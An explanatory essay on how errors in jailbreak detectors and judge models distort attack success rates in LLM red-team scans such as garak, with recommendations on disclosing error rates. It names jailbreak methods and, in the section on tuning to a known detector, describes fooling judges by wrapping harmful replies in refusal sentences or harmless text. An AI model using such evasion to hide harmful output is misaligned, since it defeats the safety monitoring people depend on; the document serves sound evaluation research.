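In practice, detectors have misclassified replies from particular models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite the case of Claude 2.1, a 2023 model that gave an unusual kind of safe reply. A rule-based detector and a GPT-4 judge both often labelled that reply as harmful, though they rarely made this mistake on other models. Checking one detector against the other would not have exposed the problem, because both made the same error.

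Judge models may also favour models from their own family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared judges' verdicts with the correct answers to benchmark questions. Judges overstated some models' accuracy more than others', with signs of this favouritism. The paper recommends measuring errors separately for each pair of judge and model. Its questions were about factual accuracy, so the effect may differ in size for safety.

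Errors distort a ranking much less when they affect all models alike. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, randomly flipped its judge's labels in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on observed disagreements. The resulting rankings stayed close to the original, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. The paper notes that this doesn't rule out systematic bias. Random flips can't reproduce a case like Claude 2.1, where the detector errs mostly on one model.

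### Auditing the gap itself

Crayton tested how well a detector's overall score predicts its accuracy in a comparison. Six models answered questions about 180 invented cities, films and scientists, under six prompt conditions. Some prompts asked the model to reconsider, and others insisted that the invented thing existed. The detector flagged any reply that made an unsupported claim about the invented thing. It used a set of rules, with a judge model for ambiguous replies.

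On a balanced sample of 288 replies, the detector had an F1 of 0.92, which is "Excellent" on garak's scale. But its FPR ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. The gap between those two prompts is 54 points using the detector's labels and 35 using the reference labels. Some of the spread in FPR may be chance, because there were only 48 replies per prompt and a statistical test did not reject equal FPRs (p = 0.11). Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in FPR would take about 292 harmless replies per prompt.

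A more direct check is to label the same cases under both prompts and compare the two gaps. Crayton did this for 300 model-question pairs.

| Comparison | Gap by detector | Gap by reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt claiming certainty, against a neutral one | +9.3 points | +2.3 points |
| Prompt also insisting that the thing exists, against the neutral one | +11.3 points | +7.0 points |
| The insisting prompt, against one telling the model to assume existence | −16.3 points | −16.7 points |

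The detector overstated the first gap by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8), and the reference gap of 2.3 points could be zero. The detector measured the third gap almost exactly, so the same detector can be adequate for one comparison in a study and misleading for another.

Crayton also tried correcting the second gap with separate error rates for each prompt. This gave a gap of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, whereas labelling the same cases directly gave an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. The reference labels came from a language model, so they may contain errors too. A second model disagreed with 4.75% of them, and changing seven of 600 labels would erase the first gap.

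Scanner users can copy the design by sending the same requests to both models, or using both attacks on one model, and having people label both replies to a random sample of the requests. If the gap between the two models or attacks on those requests differs between the human labels and the detector's, the detector is distorting the comparison.

### Attacks that draw different mistakes

Detectors can also favour one attack over another, as Nguyen and colleagues showed with a translation attack. The full study covers eight attacks, three models and three detectors. The table shows three of the attacks, with 150 combinations of request and model for each.

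| Attack | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a language with little training data | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasive rephrasing | 62% | 7% | 53% |

Translation is the most successful of the eight attacks when scored by the keyword rule or the classifier, but the least successful when scored by the judge. In 31 of 50 final replies, the model Vicuna only translated the request back into English, which the keyword rule counts as a success.

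The classifier is far more lenient than the judge on translation and far stricter on DeepInception. Raising or lowering its threshold would bring it closer to the judge on one attack and further away on the other. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for individual replies, so their figures don't show which detector is right about DeepInception.

Attacks that append meaningless strings of characters to a request may have a similar advantage, because they can make the model produce nonsense that a judge misclassifies as compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a classifier that flagged replies containing only control tokens until the researchers using it filtered them out.

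An attack can also gain an advantage when the detector helps create it. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-30B wrote the persuasive rephrasings and was also the judge that ranked this attack first. Its dual role may not have affected its verdicts, but using a different judge for the final score would have removed that doubt.

### One hit in many tries

False positives do the most damage when an attack may try many times and one hit counts as success. By the earlier hit@k calculation, a model that never fails would have a reported rate of 1 − (1 − FPR)ᵏ after k tries if the detector's mistakes were independent:

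| FPR | 1 try | 50 tries | 392 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 32% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 4% | 63% |

The column for 392 tries comes from a real comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. A 2023 study sampled eight replies at each of 49 generation settings and counted a request as successful if the best of the 392 replies passed its judge. It reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for the GCG attack, which got one final reply per request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that even with a perfect judge, a 1% chance of real success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries; false positives accumulate in the same way.

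False-positive tuning matters most when an attack gets many tries. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the reported one-try success rate by at most 0.9 points, but it lowers the reported 50-try rate for a model that never fails by 35 points. A strict setting also loses less recall over many tries, because a detector that misses one failure may catch the next. Suppose model A, from the earlier examples, has a 5% chance of failing on each try. The attack's true success rate over 50 tries is 92%. With the strict setting, which misses half of all failures, the scanner reports 73%. With the lenient setting, it reports nearly 100%, as it would for a model that never fails.

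To keep the chance of a false success below 5% over 392 tries, the false-positive rate must be at most about 0.013%. Showing that a detector is this accurate would take roughly 23,000 harmless replies without a hit, so having people read the hits is usually easier.

These figures would be lower if the false positives were concentrated in a few requests. If an average FPR of 1% came entirely from 5% of the requests, only those 5% would count as false successes after 50 tries, instead of 39%.

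Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B with no attack added. With one reply per request, all three detectors reported 0%. With 100 replies per request, the keyword rule reported 100%, the classifier 80% and the judge 50%. Some of the flagged replies were incoherent text containing words from the request. One author checked informally and estimated the real figure at about 42%.

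The single-reply test did not reveal this. A detector with an FPR of 3% has about a 22% chance of flagging none of 50 harmless replies, and a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 100. The check also suggests that much of the increase was real, since Llama 2 refused every request once but eventually gave harmful replies to many of them.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also found that repeated sampling remained much more effective than single tries after a correction for false positives, and that false positives often affected it less. Most successful runs contained several hits, which were unlikely to all be false. One hit in 10,000 tries is much weaker evidence of a failure than 20 hits in 50.

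Giving attacks different numbers of tries can reverse their ranking even if the detector stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, first allowing a rewriting attack up to 25 replies per request and DeepInception only one. Rewriting had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When they allowed both attacks at most five replies, DeepInception had the higher rate, 66% to 16%. Rewriting also had fewer starting points in the second test, which may explain part of the reversal.

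### The "coin flip" study

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026, is the largest check of how detectors perform across different attacks and models. It tested five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. The StrongREJECT judge scored the replies, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it flagged. Four other detectors scored the same replies.

On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the four detectors did little better than chance, and their accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. For unaltered harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B.

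The study also measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random real failure a higher score than a random harmless reply. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. The detector JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on replies from Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the attack.

No threshold can make a detector useful if its scores don't separate failures from harmless replies. If 200 of 1,000 replies are failures and the scores are random, a threshold that flags half of the replies catches 100 failures and wrongly flags 400 harmless replies. A stricter threshold that flags a tenth catches 20 and wrongly flags 80. Precision is 20% at both thresholds. The reported failure rate drops from 50% to 10%, but the lower rate is no more informative, because a model that never failed would get the same two rates.

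An AUROC of 0.64 is only a little more useful. If the scores of both classes followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with an FPR of 1% would catch about 3% of failures.

Best-of-N fell from first to last place on Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model. The attack tries up to 10,000 random variations of each request. The researchers corrected its success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision.

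That multiplication assumes every success had only one hit. If 22% of hits are real and mistakes are independent, a request with five hits has a 71% chance of being a real success, compared with 22% for a request with one hit. Best-of-N's estimated success rate would therefore be somewhat higher if many of its successes had several hits.

### What the labelled replies leave out

The study describes the labelled replies as "relatively balanced", with 1,437 harmful (78%) and 5,205 harmless (22%). These figures don't match, because 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts are almost certainly right and the percentages swapped. The study also says that the number of replies falls at each step of the harm scale from 1 to 5, and ratings of 3 or more count as harmful. The three highest ratings can therefore make up at most 60% of the replies, which rules out a harmful share of 78%. So about four in five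 of StrongREJECT's labelled hits were false positives.

The researchers left out StrongREJECT's passes because labelling them would have used up the budget. The other detectors would be much more accurate on a whole scan, which includes all the plain refusals.

Suppose StrongREJECT flags 500 of the 10,000 replies in a scan, of which 110 are real failures, and the other 9,500 replies are all harmless. Another detector does no better than a coin toss on the 500 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It is right on 97% of all replies, so "near chance" is a misleading description of its accuracy on the whole scan. But only 55 of the 345 replies it flags are real failures, and it reports an ASR of 3.5%, about three times the true rate of 1.1%.

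The choice of replies can greatly affect measured precision. In Crayton's data, the detector's precision for one prompt was 63% in a sample with many difficult replies and 97% in the balanced sample.

The design also leaves StrongREJECT's recall unknown. If StrongREJECT missed more failures under one attack than another, the corrected ranking would also be wrong.

Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of harm. The labellers counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even partially or with instructions that wouldn't work. A detector that looks for useful instructions would miss many of these replies even if it applied its own criterion correctly.

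The researchers offer a benchmark of the 41 requests that detectors judged most accurately. Average accuracy rises to 70% on these requests, but the researchers chose them using the same labels, so a new detector might do worse. A benchmark of easily judged requests may also leave out subtle kinds of harm.

### garak's Z-scores

Some scanners report how a model compares with others. garak's *Calibration* explains that the developers run each probe and detector on a set of reference models, which they call a "bag". They choose recent models of various sizes, with no more than two from one provider. garak then calculates the average pass rate (1 − ASR) and its standard deviation, and gives the tested model a Z-score:

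Z = (pass rate − reference average) / reference standard deviation

A Z-score of 0 is average, and garak labels any score above +1 as much better than average. The score is meaningful only if the same detector evaluated the tested model and the reference models.

Suppose the reference average is 90%, the standard deviation is 5 points and a model passes 88% of attempts. Its Z is (88 − 90)/5 = −0.4. The maintainers then tune the detector so that it stops flagging 7 harmless replies in every 100, which raises the pass rate to 95%. If garak still uses the old reference values, Z becomes (95 − 90)/5 = +1.0. If the reference scores follow a bell curve, the model now ranks ahead of 84% of its competitors instead of 34%, even though its replies haven't changed.

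The size of this effect depends on how much the reference models differ. The table uses values from garak's calibration of May 2025.

| Probe and detector | Average pass rate | Standard deviation | Change in Z if the pass rate rises 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation_Dan_11_0, dan.DAN | 40.5% | 46.4 points | 0.04 |
| DanInTheWild, MitigationBypass | 38.4% | 20.3 points | 0.10 |
| atkgen.Tox, ToxicCommentModel | 97.3% | 3.3 points | 0.61 |
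| goodside.Tag, TriggerListDetector | 99.8% | 0.9 points | 2.3 |

A small detector change therefore matters most for attacks that nearly all models resist. garak sets a minimum standard deviation, which may reduce the last value. The minimum also lets garak calculate a Z-score when every reference model has the same pass rate. In this calibration, for example, every reference model passed another probe every time.

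The first row also shows that a Z-score can be a poor guide to rank. With a standard deviation of 46 points, most reference models must have pass rates near 0% or 100%, and even a perfect pass rate gives a Z-score of only 1.3. These pass rates clearly don't follow a bell curve, and garak stores the result of a test for this.

### Comparing scans from different versions

A new scanner version can change the detectors, the attack prompts and the default settings. Garak's developers turned on a set of extra detectors by default in release 0.12.0 (July 2025), according to the release notes, but the current core configuration leaves them off.

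garak also offers a single overall score from 1 to 5, which combines pass rates and Z-scores. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* warns that "No garak score is stable over time" and tells users to compare overall scores only between runs with the same version and configuration. The tool prints a checksum with each score, and different checksums mean that two scores aren't comparable.

A team that has kept the replies from an earlier scan can separate the detector's effect from the model's. Suppose a March scan measured an ASR of 12%, and a September scan of the model's next release, run with a newer scanner, measured 4%. If the team runs the new detector on the March replies and gets 5%, then 7 points of the 8-point drop came from the detector and 1 came from the model.

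Re-scoring the old model's outputs with the new detector works only if both scans used the same prompts. If the new scanner version also changed its attacks, the team has to send the new prompts to the old model or compare only the prompts both versions share. Re-scoring also doesn't help if the new detector makes more mistakes on one model than on the other, for instance because the newer model refuses in a different style.

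Z-scores also need new reference values. garak's *analyze* tools include perf_stats, which calculates these values from a set of scan reports. In the example above, the tuned detector would also flag fewer harmless replies from the reference models. If their average rose to 96.5% and the standard deviation fell to 4 points, the model's Z would return to −0.4. The tools are meant for reports from their own version of garak, so a team may have to scan the reference models again. When garak's developers update the reference set often, it stays current, but older Z-scores become harder to compare.

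### Matching the false-positive rate

Two detectors, or two versions of one, are easier to compare at the same false-positive rate (FPR), because otherwise one could appear to catch more attacks simply by flagging more of everything. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) match FPRs to compare their commercial detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks with competitors. Where a competitor has published its FPR on a data set, they adjust their detector's threshold to match that FPR on the same data set, then compare the other results.

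Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that, in their version of the method, they choose the threshold on the same examples they use for the comparison, which slightly inflates their detector's results. Setting the threshold on one group of harmless examples and comparing on another would avoid this. When a competitor publishes no false-positive rate, Goehausen and Sousa assume 1% and mark the result.

Scanner users can apply the same idea to two models by collecting confirmed harmless replies from each, setting each model's threshold so that the same share of its harmless replies is flagged, and re-scoring both scans. Both scans then have the same false-positive rate on those replies, so a model no longer looks worse just because the detector wrongly flags more of its refusals.

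Recall can still differ. In the earlier example, raising model D's threshold until its FPR falls from 30% to 16% also lowers its recall from 90%. If recall falls to 78%, model D's reported rate becomes 47%, almost the same as model C's 46%. If it falls to 60%, the reported rate becomes 38%, and model D looks safer than model C although both fail equally often. The team therefore needs confirmed failures from both models to measure recall at the new thresholds. If the detector has no useful threshold, the team has to correct each model's reported rate using error rates measured on that model.

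## What a published score should disclose

Readers need the detector's error rates to correct a published ASR or compare it fairly with another one. If a developer publishes only an ASR of 20%, the true rate would be different under each of the three detector settings from the earlier examples.

| Setting behind the published 20% | True failure rate |
|---|---|
| Lenient | 12% |
| Tuned | 24% |
| Strict | 40% |

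The same problem affects comparisons over time. Model B really fails in 40% of attempts, but a developer who scanned it with the lenient setting last year and the strict one this year would report a fall from 44% to 20%. Most readers would assume the model had become safer. Unless the developer also reports recall and the FPR, they can't tell whether the model improved or the detector became stricter.

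Disclosure can also protect a developer whose model looks worse than it is. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-team tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Most such tools use pattern-matching detectors by default, for which the paper gives a recall of roughly 0.9 and an FPR of roughly 0.3. At those rates, a model that fails in 5% of attempts would get a reported failure rate of 33%, and about six out of seven hits would be false.

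A clean result needs the same information. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that the value of a clean result depends on how often the procedure finds a failure in a model that has the problem and how often it finds one in a model that doesn't. If those rates are 90% and 10%, a clean result is nine times as likely from the model without the problem. If both are 90%, a clean result is no evidence of safety. The paper recommends a positive control, a test on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and says that almost no evaluations report the result of one. For a scanner, the control could be a model without safety training. If the scanner reports a failure rate of only 2% on that model, a rate of 0% on another model is weak evidence that the other model is safe.

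### What publishers disclose now

According to garak's *FAQ*, the log of each run contains the model's parameters, every prompt, every reply and the scores. A reader with the full log could check the scores by labeling a sample of the replies or running another detector on them, which is impossible with only the percentages.

The same page answers "No" to the question of whether garak's results have scientific validity. It explains that the scores have no common scale, so nobody can meaningfully compare scores from different probes. This explanation leaves out detector errors, which can also distort a comparison between two models on the same probe.

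NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* shows how much a summary can leave out. The company used garak to scan a sample chatbot at four levels of protection. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, so the results are old. The table gives the share of attacks the chatbot resisted in three of the twelve categories.

| Attack category | No protection | Instructions in the prompt | Plus a filter for unwanted topics | Plus a self-check of inputs and outputs |
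|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 27.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% | 52.7% |
| Continuation | 92.8% | 69.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| MalwareGen | 50.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 100% |

In NVIDIA's garak results, adding the self-check seems to have made the bot weaker against DAN attacks. The effect may be real or due to chance. But if the scan used the MitigationBypass detector and the self-check refused in words that weren't on the detector's list, every attack it blocked would have counted as a success. NVIDIA links to the full garak reports, but the summary page doesn't give the garak version, the detectors, the thresholds or any error rates. With the detector's name, a reader would have known where to look first.

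MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which covers 39 text models, reports a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7% for its detector. The attacks are secret, and the systems tested are not named.

The detector's error rates help readers interpret a safety score. MLCommons calculates its score as one minus the share of replies the detector flags as violations. If 29.7% is the share of harmless replies that it flags, a model that never failed would score only about 70%. A score well above 70% would mean that the detector flags that model's harmless replies less often. Readers can't tell from one pair of rates for the whole benchmark whether the rates are the same for all 39 models.

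FAR.AI comes closer to full disclosure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. The paper by Timm and colleagues reports the counts behind its detector's error rates and which models the misses came from. These details matter for a ranking by cost because a missed success makes an attack look more expensive. If the detector recognises three quarters of successes and an attacker pays per try, the apparent cost of each success is a third too high.

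Research papers often omit even the definition of a failure. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave none, and 18 left it to the judge model.

The choice of detector can determine the conclusion. In one comparison of eight detectors, two disagreed about which of two models was more vulnerable.

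| Scored by | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 failures that the annotator found in Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were replies to requests for misinformation. A paper that used only this classifier would have reported Llama 3 as the safer model. If the paper had also included the classifier's error rates for each model, readers would have had reason to doubt that ranking.

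Promptfoo keeps a database of more than 400 papers on attacks and builds some of the attacks into its own scanner. Its article *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* says the company regularly can't reproduce a published ASR without reconstructing details that most papers leave out. The article lists nine questions to ask about any ASR, including whether the paper reports the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. Promptfoo says it tuned its own judges on millions of outputs, but the article doesn't report those rates for them.

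### What researchers recommend

Several groups have published lists of what should accompany an ASR. Besides those already mentioned, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, contains one. The lists overlap, but none is complete.

| What to publish | Who recommends it |
|---|---|
| The criterion for a failure | Wan and colleagues, Chouldechova and colleagues, Promptfoo |
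| The judge's prompt, model version and cutoff | Wan and colleagues |
| The judge's precision and recall on human-labelled replies from the same data | Gao |
| The judge's performance for each target model and attack | Chouldechova and colleagues, Stanford AIMS Lab |
| A corrected rate beside the raw one | Gao |
| An interval that includes detector error | Lee and colleagues, Stanford AIMS Lab |
| The number of attempts and how they combine into one result | Promptfoo, Stanford AIMS Lab |
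| The rate with no attack applied | Promptfoo |
| Results from more than one detector | Wan and colleagues |

The judge's performance for each model and attack is the most demanding item to disclose, and it matters most for comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreak studies rarely measure their judge's errors separately for each model, let alone publish them.

Recall and FPR, with the counts behind them, are more informative than how often the judge agrees with people, which many publishers would probably report. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models and criticise the practice of reporting raw agreement because it overstates how well a judge can tell good replies from bad.

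Publishers also have to say which verdicts count as a hit. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a filter that can deny a request or refer a doubtful one for review. In a single run, the false-positive rate was 11.70% and recall 94.77% under one convention, but 1.51% and 0.80% under another. The conventions seem to differ in whether a referral counts as a detection. Of 3,479 malicious records, the filter would have denied only about 28 and referred nearly 3,300. The paper recommends publishing the number of requests in each final state, which the developer already has. A scanner whose judge can return "unsure" needs the same breakdown.

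For attacks that can be retried, Stanford AIMS Lab suggests reporting how the chance of success varies between prompts. Readers can use that distribution to calculate the success rate for any number of tries, including the number their own attackers would make. Promptfoo suggests reporting the median and 95th percentile of the number of attempts before a success. The detector's errors affect both statistics, so neither is a substitute for reporting its error rates.

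### The cost of labels

The most practical objection is that human labelling takes a lot of time. If a person needs two minutes for each reply, 400 labels take about 13 hours, which a company can spare for a major release but a volunteer project may not. Reporting a separate rate for each combination of model and attack takes much longer. With five models, eight attacks and 200 labelled replies per combination, labelling would take about 270 hours.

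Much of the disclosure needs no labels, though. The configuration already contains the detector's name and version, the threshold, the rubric and the number of attempts. A team that reads its hits anyway can also publish how many it rejected, which gives a good estimate of the false-positive rate when failures are rare. Measuring recall remains expensive, and a publisher who can't do it should say so, so that readers can treat the corrected rate as a minimum. Measuring separate rates for each attack is worth the money mainly when the publisher wants to rank attacks.

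No one can use labels to correct a score if the team has discarded the data. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments to check a published comparison between two attacks because the logged data weren't detailed enough. Storing every reply costs little, and it lets someone else pay to have the replies labeled later.

### Error rates that change with the model

A second objection is that published error rates may mislead, since a detector's recall and false-positive rate on one model's replies may not hold for the next model's. This is true, and a reader who isn't told what data a rate came from might wrongly use a false-positive rate measured on ordinary chat to correct a scan full of refusals.

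But readers can often catch a rate that doesn't fit if someone publishes it. If MLCommons had published only the scores, nobody outside the consortium could have noticed that the FPR measured by Maple and colleagues was too high for the benchmark's results. The objection is therefore a good reason to disclose which models and attacks the labelled replies came from, rather than to withhold the rates.

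### Tuning a model to a known detector

Developers who know which detector will score their model could train the model to pass it. The model might learn to avoid the detector's trigger words while giving the same harmful help, which would lower its ASR without making it safer.

Gao measured how easily harmful replies can get past a judge by adding harmless text around replies that the three chat models from the earlier comparison had correctly flagged. At least one of four such additions changed the verdict in 57% to 100% of cases, depending on the judge. A single refusal sentence at the start changed it in 39% to 88% of cases. Two annotators checked 80 of the replies whose verdict had changed and found that all of them still contained the harmful material.

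These additions changed the HarmBench classifier's verdict in only 3.4% of cases. However, its weights are public, and a search that used them found short strings of text that made the classifier pass 21 of 30 harmful replies. Giving people access to the detector is therefore risky.

Publishing error rates is much safer, because a developer can't work out which replies will pass from a recall of 80% and an FPR of 1%. Separate rates for each attack reveal a little more, since a dishonest developer who saw a recall of 20% on encoded replies would know where to hide failures. A publisher could withhold that one rate until it has fixed the weakness.

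Hiding a detector doesn't make it robust, since the refusal sentence worked on Gao's chat judges without any access to their weights. Hiding it also prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes or using it to rescore old replies. A publisher that keeps its detector private should at least publish the criterion and the error rates, and should rescore the previous release itself whenever the detector changes.

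### Red teaming without a rate

Some red teaming doesn't need these disclosures. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude from their argument red teaming done to find examples of bad behaviour, which they compare to an existence proof. One transcript of a working jailbreak shows that the model can fail, and a reader can confirm this without knowing the detector's recall.

This exemption ends when the publisher turns the examples into a percentage. To report 12 working jailbreaks, a publisher needs 12 transcripts that someone has read, but a claim that the model resisted 98% of attacks covers every reply, including those that nobody read.

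### Official guidance

Official guidance on AI evaluation covers much of this, but not for red-team scans. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models, including a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March.

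The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in July. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. They should also keep the judge's logs, record the scoring settings and use the same graders for every model they compare. If they revise a rubric, they should record what they changed, why, and how the results changed. They should keep the data used to tune prompts and other settings separate from the data behind the final result.

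A maintainer who followed these rules would have most of the material for a good disclosure. But the document excludes red-team testing, even when automated, and the interpretation of results. It also leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should put first. Scanner publishers can borrow the rules, but the document doesn't recommend that they do.

### Precedents in other fields

Other fields with imperfect detectors have had reporting rules for years. Under STARD 2015, a checklist for studies of medical tests, authors should define the cut-off for a positive result, explain it and say whether they chose it in advance. They should also include a table comparing test results with the reference standard. If scanner reports followed the first rule, readers could tell whether someone had raised the threshold after seeing the score.

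NIST tests face recognition algorithms by setting each one's threshold to give the same rate of false matches, then comparing how often they fail to match two photos of the same person. AV-Comparatives tests antivirus software on clean files as well as malware, and gives lower awards to products with many false alarms.

The OWASP Benchmark, a test for tools that look for security flaws in code, scores each tool by its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, so a tool that flags everything gets zero. This difference can't replace the two separate rates. The lenient setting scores higher than the tuned setting (0.85 versus 0.79), but it reports nearly three times the true rate for model A.

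### A disclosure for model A

This invented disclosure covers a scan of model A with the tuned detector. The last column gives a use for each line, and the intervals are at the 95% level.

| Line | Entry | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The reply would help someone carry out the harmful request, even if it opens with a refusal | Check that the score covers the harms that matter to them |
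| Detector | Trained classifier, version 2.3, which reads the request and the reply | Avoid comparing the score with scans from other versions |
| Threshold | 0.7 (0.4 in the previous report) | See that the detector has become stricter |
| Date fixed | 2 November, three days before the scan | Rule out a threshold chosen to suit the result |
| Tuning data | 600 replies from earlier scans, none used to measure errors | Check that the error rates come from fresh replies |
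| Benign corpus | 1,000 safe replies from model A to the same two attacks in an earlier scan | Judge whether the FPR should apply to this scan |
| FPR | 10 of 1,000, or 1.0% (0.5% to 1.8%); role-play attack 2 of 500, encoding attack 8 of 500 | Estimate how much of the ASR is false alarms |
| Recall | 160 of 200 failures, or 80% (74% to 85%), all from three other models | Estimate how many failures the scan missed |
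| Raw ASR | 50 of 1,000, or 5.0% (3.8% to 6.5%) | Redo the correction with other error rates |
| Same replies at the old threshold | 143 of 1,000, or 14.3% | Separate the effect of tuning from a change in the model |
| Corrected ASR | 5.1% (3.2% to 7.1%) | Compare the model with a safety limit |
| Attempts per goal | One reply to each of 1,000 requests, no retries | Avoid comparing the score with best-of-many results |
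| Review policy | Two people read all 50 hits and confirmed 40; the raw ASR keeps all 50 | Check the FPR against the scan itself |

Suppose the previous release had a published ASR of 15%, measured on the same requests at the old threshold. The line for the old threshold gives 14.3% for the new release, so the rate at that threshold fell by less than one percentage point. Nearly all of the two-thirds drop in the headline ASR came from tuning, but a reader who saw only the two headline numbers would take the whole drop as a reduction in failures.

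The review line lets a reader check the FPR. The reviewers rejected 10 hits and the detector passed 950 replies, which gives an FPR of 10/960, or 1.04%. This is very close to the 1.0% from the benign corpus, so the 1.0% figure probably holds for this scan. If the reviewers had rejected 30 hits, the FPR in the scan would have been about 3%, and the correction would have been wrong.

Recall is the least certain figure in the disclosure, because none of the 200 failures used to estimate it came from model A. If the detector caught only half of model A's failures, the corrected rate would be 8.2%, outside the published interval. The interval accounts for the small number of labels but not for differences in recall between models. A buyer who can't accept a rate of 8% should ask the developer to label a random sample of the 950 replies that the detector passed.

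The interval also matters for a buyer with a limit of 5%. Model A's raw ASR is 5.0%, but the interval runs from 3.2% to 7.1%, so the scan doesn't show that the model meets the limit.

These results are less useful for comparing the two attacks. The detector made 8 false alarms on the encoding attack and 2 on the other, which would make the encoding attack look stronger than it is. But with only 10 false alarms in total, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time. The developer would need a larger benign corpus before anyone could rank the two attacks with confidence.
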